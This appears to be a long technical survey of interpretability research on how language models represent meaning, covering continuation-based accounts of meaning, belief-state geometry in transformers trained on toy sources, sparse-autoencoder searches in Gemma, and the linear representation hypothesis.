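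The caption already contained all the information about the scene, so generation can only have made that information easier to read off. This supports using continuations as a measuring tool. It gives weaker support to the claim that meaning consists of continuations, because Wang and colleagues measured activations instead of probabilities and asked for a visual description.

### Red, blue and the French flag

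Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos (2021) had already given a mathematical account of the same kind in *An Enriched Category Theory of Language*. Category theory describes objects through the arrows between them. Here the objects are expressions, and an arrow runs from one expression to another if the second contains the first, as "red firetruck" contains "red". The Yoneda lemma implies that an object's arrows to everything else determine it completely. As a first approximation, then, the meaning of "red" is the collection of all expressions that contain it.

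That collection includes both "red firetruck" and "red idea", although people write the first far more often. "Enriching" the category means attaching a number to each arrow, here the probability that the longer expression extends the shorter one. Bradley and colleagues use made-up values of 0.02 for "red firetruck", 0.00001 for "red idea" and 0 for "blue sky", which doesn't contain "red". The meaning of "red" becomes the whole list of these numbers. Taking the negative logarithm can also turn them into distances, with "red firetruck" about 3.9 units from "red", "red idea" about 11.5, and "blue sky" infinitely far away.

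This construction is attractive because it lets us combine meanings. "Red or blue" takes the larger of the two numbers for each expression, and "red and blue" the smaller, just as in the entailment test above. Another operation behaves like "if … then". Leaving the probabilities aside, "red" implies "blue" in a given context if every text that contains both the context and "red" also contains "blue". Bradley and colleagues give the example "red implies blue in the context of French flag". The implication fails in the context of "ruby", because many texts mention a red ruby and nothing blue.

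The implication in this example is false if even one text contains "French flag" and "red" but not "blue", and "The French flag has a red stripe" is such a text. Using probabilities doesn't fix this. The graded version takes the lowest value, over all texts *d*, of a ratio whose numerator is the probability that *d* extends "blue". This numerator is zero for the sentence about the stripe, so the implication has degree zero. Since a language model gives every text at least a tiny probability, almost any implication between two unrelated words would also have degree zero. The operation also concerns which words occur together, and a text can be about a blue flag without using the word "blue".

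Bradley and Vigneaux (2025), in *The magnitude of categories of texts enriched by language models*, calculate the numbers from an actual model. They draw an arrow from one text to another only if the second begins with the first, and they get the arrow's number by multiplying the next-token probabilities of the added tokens. For any unfinished text, the numbers for all its complete outputs then sum to one. They also derive a formula for the magnitude of the whole category, a measure of its effective size, which depends on the entropy of the model's next-token predictions after every possible prompt. The magnitude describes a model as a whole and doesn't compare two meanings. *Transparent Semantic Spaces* (2025) applies the construction to single words, replacing each word with the conditional probabilities of its extensions to get word vectors that people can interpret.

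Bradley and Vigneaux cite the similarity results of Liu and colleagues as evidence that the construction captures meaning. Those results support the general idea of representing a text by its continuations, but they don't test the implication operation.

### Exact sameness almost never occurs

In the language of even a's, two prefixes could agree on every continuation because each continuation was either allowed or not. A language model gives each continuation a real-valued probability, so nearly every sentence is in a class of its own, as it was under the rule that whole vectors must match. Liu and colleagues use distances for this reason, but a distance threshold, like a cosine threshold, isn't transitive, so it doesn't sort sentences into classes.

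Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, apply the threshold to token probabilities before comparing prefixes. They count a continuation as acceptable if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above some minimum, usually 1%. Two prefixes are equivalent if they have the same acceptable continuations. This relation is transitive, although the cut-off is arbitrary.

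They used it to test models trained on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride gives a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "east". If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, they should allow the same continuations. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and some from random walks.

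| Training routes | Predicted next move is legal | Same continuations accepted after two routes to the same place | Continuations that separate two places correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, altered distances | about 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 50% | 100% |

All three models would have passed a test of the next move alone. The differences also mattered in practice. Without detours, 99% of the shortest-route model's journeys were valid, but only 8% were valid when the researchers replaced a tenth of its moves with random legal ones. Large language models had similar trouble with seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it accepted the same further clues after both only 21% of the time.

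On the continuation account, these models give different meanings to two routes that lead to the same place. We need the street map, or some other standard outside the model, to call that a mistake. The account describes what a text means to a particular model, including whatever the model has got wrong.

Short continuations can also hide real differences. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players keep dropping discs until a tall grid is full. Every board allows the same moves until a column fills up. With 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time. Similarly, a remark in the first chapter of a detective novel may matter only in the last, and twenty tokens of continuation would probably not reveal its importance.

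### A table of pasts and futures

Even without exact classes, the continuations might have a simple structure. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built a table with a row for each of up to 10,000 beginnings of text, which they call histories, and columns for up to 10,000 futures. For each history and future, the table holds the model's scores for 50 likely tokens that could follow the two together. They also matched histories to those with the most similar rows, and most of the pairs they display are related in meaning.

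They also found that the table has approximately low rank, meaning that mixing a few basic rows in different proportions nearly reproduces all the others. A fairly short list of proportions can therefore represent a history's whole row. For the open model OLMo-7b, the part that the basic rows miss shrinks fast enough as more of them are used that, if the trend continues, a larger table would not need a longer list for the same accuracy. An untrained model showed no such pattern.

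The relations between histories also mostly held when the futures changed. Golowich and colleagues shuffled all the tokens among the futures until they were nonsense, and most combinations of rows that had cancelled out before still did. This suggests that the relations don't depend on a particular choice of continuations. Liu and colleagues had found a different result on a smaller scale. When they used the same 20 continuations for every comparison, instead of fresh ones written for each pair, the correlation with human ratings on one validation set fell from 74.7 to 49.4, or to 53.3 with 40 continuations. Even 40 may be too few. The two tests also measure different things, since a table can keep its linear structure even if its distances don't match human ratings.

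### Four classes of door sentences

The continuation account does not sort the eight door sentences by truth, because what follows a sentence also depends on its language. The sentence after "The door is open." is likely to be in English, perhaps "Come in." After "La porte est ouverte." it is more likely to be "Entrez." Even on the generous assumption that only the language and the state of the door affect what follows, the sentences fall into four classes of two: English and open, English and shut, French and open, French and shut. "The door is open." and "La porte est ouverte." therefore have different meanings on this account, although each is the standard translation of the other.

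Real text would split them further. People tend to write "The door is not shut." when someone has assumed it is shut, so the next sentence may well correct or explain something. All eight sentences would then be in separate classes.

Punctuation also affects the results. For their main results, Liu and colleagues added a full stop to any sentence that lacked final punctuation. Without this step, the average for Falcon-7B fell from 65.7 to 60.1, because a sentence with no full stop may continue. The kind of input matters even more. They also tested LLaVA, a model that takes both images and text. It usually continued a picture by describing it and a caption by carrying on the text, often in an unpredictable direction. A picture and its caption therefore had quite different continuations even when they showed the same scene.

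Texts that differ in content can also have similar continuations. A model trained as an assistant may answer two unrelated harmful requests with much the same refusal. On this account the requests would then have similar meanings, even though a person reading them can easily tell what each one asks for. *LLM2Vec-Gen* makes practical use of this tendency. Its vectors represent the response instead of the request, which reduced the retrieval of harmful content by up to 22.6%.

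### Choosing which continuations count

A defender of the account can restrict the continuations, as Park and Choi restrict the contexts. If only fixed-form answers to "Can someone walk through?" count, such as "1" or "0", a model that answers correctly again yields the two truth classes. Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, proves a general result for an observer with limited memory that acts on its surroundings and sees only part of them. Any fixed family of tests determines one smallest grouping that preserves everything those tests can detect, so choosing the tests also fixes the classes. The proof covers finite decision problems and exact equality, so it doesn't remove the difficulty with a language model's real-valued probabilities.

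A prompt can have a similar effect. When Liu and colleagues added "This sentence implies" to the end of each sentence, the average correlation for LLaMA-13B rose from 65.3 to 77.8, slightly above the specially trained SimCSE-BERT. The added words make the model write consequences of the sentence, with less small talk or scene-setting. For pictures and captions, a prompt that asked for a description in both cases raised the correlation from 57.1 to 67.6. *Interpretable Measures of Conceptual Similarity by Complexity-Constrained Descriptive Auto-Encoding* (2024) treats continuations as one kind of description. It compares two items by how well descriptions of limited complexity fit each of them, and the distance between continuations is a special case of this measure.

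These repairs work, but they make the account less independent, and its independence was what made it attractive. Somebody has to decide that the state of the door matters and the language doesn't. Soatto and colleagues said that this kind of outside choice was unavoidable.

The other reply is to accept the fine classes and treat them as a foundation. If two texts had the same continuation distribution, the model would respond identically to any question added to the end of either, whether about truth, language or tone. Any grouping of texts based on the answers is therefore a coarser version of the grouping by continuations. On this view, the continuation distribution contains the ordinary meaning of "The door is open." along with its language, its style and the topics it tends to lead to. To isolate the ordinary meaning, one has to specify which differences between texts to ignore.

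## Do a model's activations record which histories predict the same future?

The continuation account concerns a model's outputs, so it doesn't specify how the activations are organised. A model could produce the same probabilities after two different texts through unrelated computations. Alternatively, its activations might be similar whenever two texts have the same distribution of continuations, which would link that distribution to a part of the network. Researchers have tested this mostly on artificial sources of text, for which they can calculate the correct probability of every continuation.

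### Grouping histories by their futures

The tests rest on computational mechanics, a theory of how processes store and use information. The physicists Crutchfield and Young introduced its central definition in 1989, as Shalizi recounts in *Prediction Processes* (2016). Two histories belong to the same causal state if every possible future is equally probable after both:

*h* ~ *h′* if and only if P(*f* | *h*) = P(*f* | *h′*) for every future *f*

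This is the Myhill–Nerode relation with probabilities in place of "allowed" and "not allowed". "Predictive state" is a more accurate name than "causal state", because the definition concerns what to expect from a source, not what would happen if someone interfered with it. The probabilities are those of the source, and a model's continuation distribution matches them only if the model predicts perfectly.

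Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and keeps tossing it. One coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. After any history of tosses, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the chosen coin is the 0.8 coin.

| History | Probability with the 0.8 coin | Probability with the 0.2 coin | Belief in the 0.8 coin | Heads next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HT or TH | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
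| H | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| HHT, HTH or THH | 0.128 | 0.032 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| HH | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

For HHT, the belief is 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8, and the probability of heads next is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Each head multiplies the odds on the 0.8 coin by four and each tail divides them by four, so the belief depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. H, HHT, HTH and THH each have one more head than tails, so they form one class despite their different lengths.

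There is a class for every possible difference, so two coins produce infinitely many classes. Predicting a source's output can therefore take far more states than generating it. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, define causal states for infinitely long histories. Such a history would reveal which coin produced it, leaving only two classes. The classes in the table are what they call transient causal states, which an observer passes through while still working out which coin it is.

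With the coins, the probability of the next toss is enough to identify the class, but this isn't true of every source. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer starts reading at an unknown point. After "01" the random bit must come next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after "10". But the symbol after next is certainly 0 after "01", while after "10" it is 1 with probability 0.75. The two histories therefore belong to different classes, though the next symbol alone doesn't distinguish them. Causal states are the classes obtained by grouping histories that give the same probabilities for futures of every length.

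An observer who remembers only the class can predict as well as one who remembers the whole history, and any other grouping with this property must be at least as fine. The observer can find the next class from the current class and the next symbol, without rereading the history, because if *u* and *v* are in the same class, then so are *ua* and *va* for any symbol *a* that can come next. To see this, take any future *F*. The sequence "*a*, then *F*" is also a possible future, so it has the same probability after *u* as after *v*. Dividing by the probability of *a*, which is also the same for both, shows that *F* has the same probability after *ua* as after *va*.

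### Beliefs about hidden states

The choice of coin is a hidden state, because the tosses depend on it but don't show it directly. In most sources of interest the hidden state also changes as the source runs. A belief state is the list of probabilities of the hidden states, given the text so far. "Belief" means nothing more than this list. When a symbol *x* arrives, the new belief in hidden state *j* is

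*b′*(*j*) = Σᵢ *b*(*i*) · P(*x*, *j* | *i*) / P(*x*)

Here P(*x*, *j* | *i*) is the probability that a source in state *i* emits *x* and moves to *j*, and P(*x*) is the sum of the same products over every *j*. The source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit starts at each of these three positions with probability 1/3. If the first symbol is a 1, the random bit comes next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the second symbol is a 0, the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next.

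Two histories that lead to the same belief predict the same future. A belief state can therefore label a predictive state, and it also has a position. With three hidden states, a belief consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty in one hidden state. The triangle is an example of a simplex, which is a line segment for two hidden states and a tetrahedron for four.

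### A fractal in a small transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3, a source with three hidden states and three tokens. Each token moves every belief to a new point in the triangle. Because the same three moves apply repeatedly, the reachable beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that recurs at smaller and smaller scales. The transformer received only tokens and was trained only to predict the next one.

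The researchers calculated the correct belief for every possible input and used linear regression to predict it from the 64 numbers of the final activation. The regression identified a plane in which the activations closely reproduced the fractal. The fit improved gradually during the model's training. It also held up when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression could not produce a fractal from arbitrary data.

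They also used a source that emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the two differ. This source has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token probabilities. Distances between the beliefs read from the transformer closely followed distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and followed differences in next-token probabilities much less well (0.31). So the activations distinguished histories that give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. The full arrangement of beliefs appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all layers into one list, so a search for meanings at one layer could miss it.

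A transformer may not need such a record, because attention lets it consult earlier tokens at every step. The record also doesn't have to be linear, although training tends to produce a linear one. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the two-bit task perfectly without a linear arrangement of beliefs.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer approximates these beliefs. Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, while attention handles all earlier tokens at once. The trained attention head starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier token, which shrinks exponentially with distance. Because these corrections ignore how tokens combine, they produce an incorrect fractal, which the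 MLP then brings close to the correct one. Both fractals were visible along the directions in which the activations varied most, without fitting to the correct beliefs.

Text can also come from a mixture of sources, as in the coin example. Ray, Riechers and Shai found in *The geometry of nonergodic composition* that a transformer trained on such a mixture has a separate cone of activations for each source. Each cone grows or shrinks with the evidence for its source in the text.

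### Does the network use the beliefs?

Shai and colleagues did not test whether their transformer used the plane they had found. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the same trained network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They fitted a plane by ordinary regression, then shifted activations within it to change the belief by a known amount, but the output barely changed. They fitted a second plane by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Beliefs read from this plane were about 40 times less accurate, but shifting activations within it changed the predictions mostly as Bayes' rule requires.

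Ordinary regression gives each direction a weight equal to its covariance with the belief divided by its variance. A direction along which activations hardly vary can therefore get a large weight from a weak correlation. In this network, one such direction accounted for 91.5% of the squared weight. The network does not use the projection that produced the nearly perfect fractal, and the plane that does affect its predictions shows a visibly distorted triangle. The Mess3 results still support the claim that activations carry usable beliefs, but the geometry is less exact than the original picture suggested.

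*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) raises a different problem, using two-layer transformers trained on sources with four hidden states. The tokens revealed the state more clearly in some sources than in others. A probe recovered the correct beliefs well (R² from 0.78 to 0.93), but it did about equally well on an untrained transformer with random weights. Predicting the beliefs from the last four tokens alone worked as well or better. For these sources, recent tokens contain most of the information that determines the belief, and even random weights carry that information into the activations.

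Interventions gave stronger evidence. The source of the text always had four discrete states. X sorted the transformer's activations into four clusters and replaced an activation with one from another text. When the state was easy to identify from the tokens, a replacement from a different cluster changed the output 27 times as much as one from the same cluster. When the state was hard to identify, both changes were tiny, and setting the activation to the centre of the correct cluster worked no better than setting it to the centre of a wrong one. The activations therefore formed four useful classes only when the tokens made the states easy to identify.

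### One belief for each hidden variable

Real text depends on many things at once. The eight door sentences vary in the state of the door, the language and the wording, with two options for each. A belief over all eight combinations needs seven numbers, since the probabilities sum to one. Separate beliefs about the three variables need only three numbers, and they lose no information if the variables remain independent given the text so far.

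In *Transformers learn factored representations* (February 2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues tested which arrangement training produces. They ran five small sources side by side, three of the Mess3 type and two of another kind, and gave each combination of outputs its own token, so the 432 tokens didn't reveal that there were five parts. A joint belief would need 242 dimensions, and five separate beliefs would need 10 in total. Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to cover 95% of the variation in the activations. After training, it took 11. The main model had only 120 dimensions, too few for a full joint belief, but models with 480 gave similar results.

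The beliefs about different sources also lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The researchers varied one source at a time and counted the dimensions the activations occupied. The five counts added up to 14, compared with 12 for all the sources together, so the subspaces overlapped slightly. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time, showed a similar pattern, though it was less clear in wider networks.

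In the last experiment, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens were replaced, so the correct beliefs about the five sources became correlated, and keeping a separate belief about each source was no longer correct. With 20% of tokens replaced, the model stayed close to the 10-dimensional arrangement anyway. With more noise, it reached that arrangement within a few hundred training steps and only later expanded. Shai and colleagues read this as a built-in preference for treating the world as made of parts. Another possible explanation is that separate beliefs bring most of the improvement in prediction, so training finds them first.

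If large models work this way, a model could hold the state of the door in one subspace and the language in another. Someone interested only in the door could then read just the first subspace. This could avoid a difficulty of the continuation account, which gives a sentence and its translation different meanings.

### Ordinary language has no answer key

All these experiments compare activations with beliefs that the researchers calculated from a known source. No one can do this for English. Infinitely many hidden-state descriptions can generate the same text. Any source of tokens fits the definition if the number of hidden states may be infinite, so language fits it trivially. Predictive states are unique, but finding them would require knowing the true probability of every continuation of every text. Shai and colleagues (2024) also expect the beliefs for natural language to need more dimensions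 than an activation has, so a model could store them only in compressed form.

Toy sources show that next-token training can organise activations by predicted futures when the source is small and has such a structure, but they can't show which variables, if any, a large model tracks this way when it reads a novel.

Some experiments have given pretrained models prompts that depend on a hidden variable. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that a model's estimates of the distribution behind a list of numbers lie on curved surfaces in activation space, but left open whether this extends to ordinary language. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), the hidden variable was a user's preferences among flights. Probes could read fine-tuned models' beliefs about those preferences from their middle layers, but could not establish whether the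 models' predictions depended on those beliefs.

### Searching for triangles in Gemma

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (April 2026), Levinson searched for beliefs in Gemma-2-9B, a pretrained open model from Google, without knowing the hidden states in advance. Levinson trained no probe on known beliefs, but took a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 directions at layer 20 and grouped the directions that lay in a common low-dimensional subspace. For each group, Levinson used a second network to fit a simplex to the activations, with the most extreme ones at its corners. This gave every token a set of coordinates that summed to one, as the probabilities in a belief do. On a toy transformer with five known sources, the method recovered all five, with an average R² of 0.61.

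It found 13 promising groups in Gemma, of which 11 were shaped like triangles and two like tetrahedra. Three groups of randomly chosen directions passed the same geometric screening, so the shape alone is weak evidence.

A triangle can appear even when the activations don't encode a belief. Suppose a model represents a text's formality on a single scale. A sparse autoencoder may cover the scale with three directions, one each for casual, neutral and formal text. Most texts then activate one direction strongly, and a fitting program can fit a triangle with a corner for each direction. The corners are parts of one scale, and the coordinates are not probabilities. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact.

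Sparse autoencoders readily produce such tilings. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), an autoencoder trained on points around a circle reduced its training loss slightly by giving each direction its own arc. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) also found directions that cover overlapping stretches of calendar years and days of the week.

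Levinson tests for tiling by comparing how well the best single feature and the full set of coordinates predict the next token. If each corner is just a separate feature, the two should do about equally well. If the coordinates record a mixture of the corners, the full set should do better, especially in the interior of the triangle, where no corner dominates. Levinson ran the comparison on the probabilities of 50 tokens, once near the corners and once in the interior. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one version, and two passed both. None of the random groups passed either version.

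This rules out only the simplest form of tiling, because it compares three or four coordinates with a single feature. Three coordinates may locate a text on a scale of formality better than any one of the three features does, even if no belief is involved. A fairer comparison would use all the features in the group together. Levinson allows that the group with the clearest result, which has 26 features, may combine several overlapping distinctions. There are also too few random groups to settle much, because even if they passed as often as the real ones, all three would fail about 23% of the time.

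The most interesting group had six features and seemed to represent grammatical person as a triangle, with corners for the third, first and second person. Levinson pushed activations towards a corner, and another language model judged whether the continuation matched. The average score was 0.42, the highest of any group, though one random group reached 0.36. The effect was clearest between first and third person. The judge could hardly recognise the second-person corner even in text that Levinson had not altered. Inside the triangle, the coordinates predicted worse than the best single feature. These results are some evidence that Gemma distinguishes "I" texts from "she" texts here, but not that it records the intermediate degrees of belief that would distinguish a belief from a category.

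### A hidden variable planted in text

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (August 2026), Jerpelea tried to produce natural-looking text with a known latent variable. A smaller Gemma model wrote 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each. At every token, Jerpelea pushed the model's activations along one of eight unrelated directions from a sparse autoencoder, arranged in a ring. The active direction stayed the same for the next token with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours in the ring, so each direction lasted about 20 tokens on average.

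At every step, Jerpelea recomputed the earlier activations without the push, so each token depended only on the visible text and the current direction. An ideal observer who knows the ring and the writing model's probabilities can then apply Bayes' rule exactly. A new transformer with 110 million parameters learned from the text alone. At its best layer, a probe predicted the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49 and picked the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing.

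One control model was trained on text written without any pushing. Its activations matched the beliefs poorly, although the probe still identified the direction more often than chance. A second control, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the ring documents. Most of the result therefore comes from recognising the eight directions in the text, and knowledge of the ring adds only about 0.08. Knowing the ring gives no advantage before the first change of direction in a document, and the second control and the ring model performed equally well there, as expected if the ring model had learned how the hidden variable moves.

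Jerpelea also asked whether the eight states themselves, rather than beliefs about them, were arranged in a ring. The average activations for each state fell on a ring in the correct order. But short-term memory could explain this, since text just after a change still carries traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour. When Jerpelea recalculated the averages using only text before the first change, the ring disappeared from the two main directions of variation. A direct search still found a plane in which a ring accounted for 38% of the variation between the averages, and the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In both control models, the true order did not fit unusually well.

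The directions had no prior connection, so this order must have come from how the states followed one another in the text. The evidence is correlational, covers only one ring, one set of directions and one writing model, and concerns a variable that somebody put into the text. Jerpelea proposes estimating how some natural variable, perhaps a syntactic one, changes from token to token in a real training corpus, then predicting its arrangement in a model such as OLMo before looking at the activations.

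## Is a concept a direction in activation space?

In the toy sources of the last section, a belief about three hidden states took a plane to represent. Many researchers look for something simpler, a single direction for each concept. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 new papers used the phrase in 2023 and 447 did in 2025.

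The survey separates the strong claim that every concept a network uses is a direction from the weak claim that some are. The strong claim is false, because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak claim is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can reply that any counterexample isn't one of the concepts it covers. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify one model, one layer, one attribute and one set of texts for each claim.

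Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on which attribute it is trained to predict. In a small network trained on move lists from the board game Othello, linear probes classified pieces as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but classified them as "mine" or "yours" with 99% accuracy.

### Finding a direction from averages

The simplest way to find a concept direction is the difference of means. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and four of the door sentences gave these:

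| Sentence | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The door is open. | (4, 1) | 11 |
| La porte est ouverte. | (5, 3) | 12 |
| The door is shut. | (1, 2) | 1 |
| La porte est fermée. | (2, 4) | 2 |

The two "open" activations average (4.5, 2) and the two "shut" ones average (1.5, 3). Subtracting the "shut" average from the "open" average gives (3, −1), the direction from shut to open. A sentence's score measures how far its activation lies along this direction. The first sentence's activation is (4, 1), so its score is 3 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 11.

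The point halfway between the averages, (3, 2.5), scores 6.5, which is a natural threshold. Every sentence scores either above 6.5 or not, so the direction and threshold together divide all sentences into two classes, including sentences that weren't used to compute the averages. For example, "The door is ajar." might score 6 or 7, and the threshold would still put it in one of the two classes.

A probe also produces a direction, the list of weights it uses to compute its score. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that this is a different kind of object from a difference of means. Suppose we recorded the second number in units ten times smaller, making its values ten times as large. The difference of means would change from (3, −1) to (3, −10), but the weights would have to change from (3, −1) to (3, −0.1) to give every sentence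 the same score. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, and that evidence for one need not support another.

### Pairs of words that differ in one respect

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) worked out how two of these claims fit together. They treat a concept as anything that can vary in isolation and specify it by pairs of possible next words that differ only in that respect. "King" and "queen" are such a pair for gender, as are "man" and "woman". Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary whatever the value of the other. Gender and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be changed from English into both languages at once.

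A concept can have a direction in two places. One is the space of final activations, where *h* stands for the text so far. The other is the final matrix, whose row *w* for each token is here called the token's output vector. When we compare two tokens, the total in the softmax cancels:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = *h* · (*w*(queen) − *w*(king))

Gender has an output direction if *w*(queen) − *w*(king), *w*(woman) − *w*(man) and the differences for all other such pairs point the same way. That direction works as a probe, because the activation's position along it gives the log-odds for every pair, up to a scale factor. Gender has an input direction if the activations for pairs of texts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," always differ in the same direction. Adding the input direction to an activation raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing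 the odds of French over English.

A concept's output direction can differ from the direction we add to change only that concept. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the output direction is (1, 0) for the door's state and (1, 1) for language. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the log-odds of both "open" and French by 1, because its dot product with each output direction is 1. To change only the door's state, we have to add something like (1, −1), whose dot product is 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (1, 1).

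### The causal inner product

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles. The usual rule multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Training doesn't single out this rule, because one could stretch or shear all the output vectors and make a compensating change to the activations, which would change the angles between concept directions but leave every probability the same.

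Park, Choe and Veitch therefore choose a rule under which causally separable concepts are at right angles, and call it a causal inner product. For the example above, this one works:

⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = u₁v₁ − u₁v₂ − u₂v₁ + 2u₂v₂

This rule gives 0 for (1, 0) and (1, 1). It also links the two kinds of direction, because multiplying (1, 0) by any vector *v* gives v₁ − v₂, which is the ordinary product of *v* with (1, −1), the direction that changes only the state. Park, Choe and Veitch prove that this link holds generally if there are enough separable concepts to span the space. The same set of word pairs can then be used to find both a probe and a vector for steering the model.

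To estimate the rule for a real model, they assume that learning that a random vocabulary word is French says almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to

⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *u*ᵀ Cov(*w*)⁻¹ *v*

where Cov(*w*) is the covariance matrix of all the output vectors. The assumption still leaves one free choice per dimension, and they settled these by taking the simplest option, having no principle that would pick out another.

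"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, including verb forms, plurals, gender and pairs of languages. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with the average difference for the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The French-to-Spanish direction separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, while the gender direction did not. With the prompt "Long live the", adding increasing amounts of the gender direction to the model's activations made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five.

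Word pairs can't specify every concept. As *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes, truthfulness has no matching pair of single tokens. A pair can also fit several concepts. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in first letter and rank in a pack of cards.

### Animals, mammals and right angles

"Animal" has no opposite word. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to such concepts. They proved that if a perfect direction for "animal" exists, all animal words lie equally far along it and, with a suitable choice of origin, all other words lie at zero. If "dog" lay farther along it than "cat", making animals more likely would also favour "dog" over "cat". The shared distance gives the direction a length, making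 it a vector that one can add and subtract. A category such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} is then represented by a solid shape with one member's vector at each corner.

By the same reasoning, raising the probability of animals should not change the odds of mammals against birds. The "animal" vector must therefore be perpendicular to both the difference between "mammal" and "bird" and the difference between "mammal" and "animal".

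Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B with 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of categories. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words, and the remaining words lay close to the predicted distance along it. On average, adding the plant-to-animal vector raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. The second change varied across individual word pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.22.

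The right angles are weaker evidence than they seem. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, an online critique, reports that the same code also gave nearly right angles for joy and sadness, for categories of randomly chosen objects, and for a model whose output vectors were random numbers. A right angle has a cosine of 0, and the cosine between two random directions in *n* dimensions is typically about 1/√*n*, or 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B. Random categories also formed solid shapes, because a few points in a space with that many dimensions nearly always do.

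Park and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. When they replaced each parent category with a random one, the right angles disappeared. But Lee and colleagues point out that this was bound to happen. If the vectors *m* and *r* are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between *m* − *r* and *r* is −0.71, whatever the two vectors stand for. In a more convincing control, Park and colleagues estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, using first the real output vectors and then the same vectors shuffled among the words. The cosines stayed near 0 for the real vectors but were about −0.2 for the shuffled ones.

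The structure that does exist may have a simpler cause. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) note that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. They prove that word vectors built from co-occurrence counts separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. They found this pattern in simple word vectors and in Gemma 2B's output vectors. On their account, the approximate right angles follow from word statistics, and the model needs no special mechanism for hierarchies.

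### Why next-token training might produce directions

Part of the answer is that the output layer is linear. Suppose two models with activations of the same length give identical next-token probabilities after every text. Let *h* be a model's activation and *w*(*y*) its output vector for token *y*. For any token *y* and a fixed reference token 0, *h* · (*w*(*y*) − *w*(0)) is the log-ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, so it must be the same in both models. If these differences between output vectors span the whole space, one model's activation is a linear function of the other's. A linear function keeps parallel differences parallel, so a concept that is a direction in one model is also a direction in the other.

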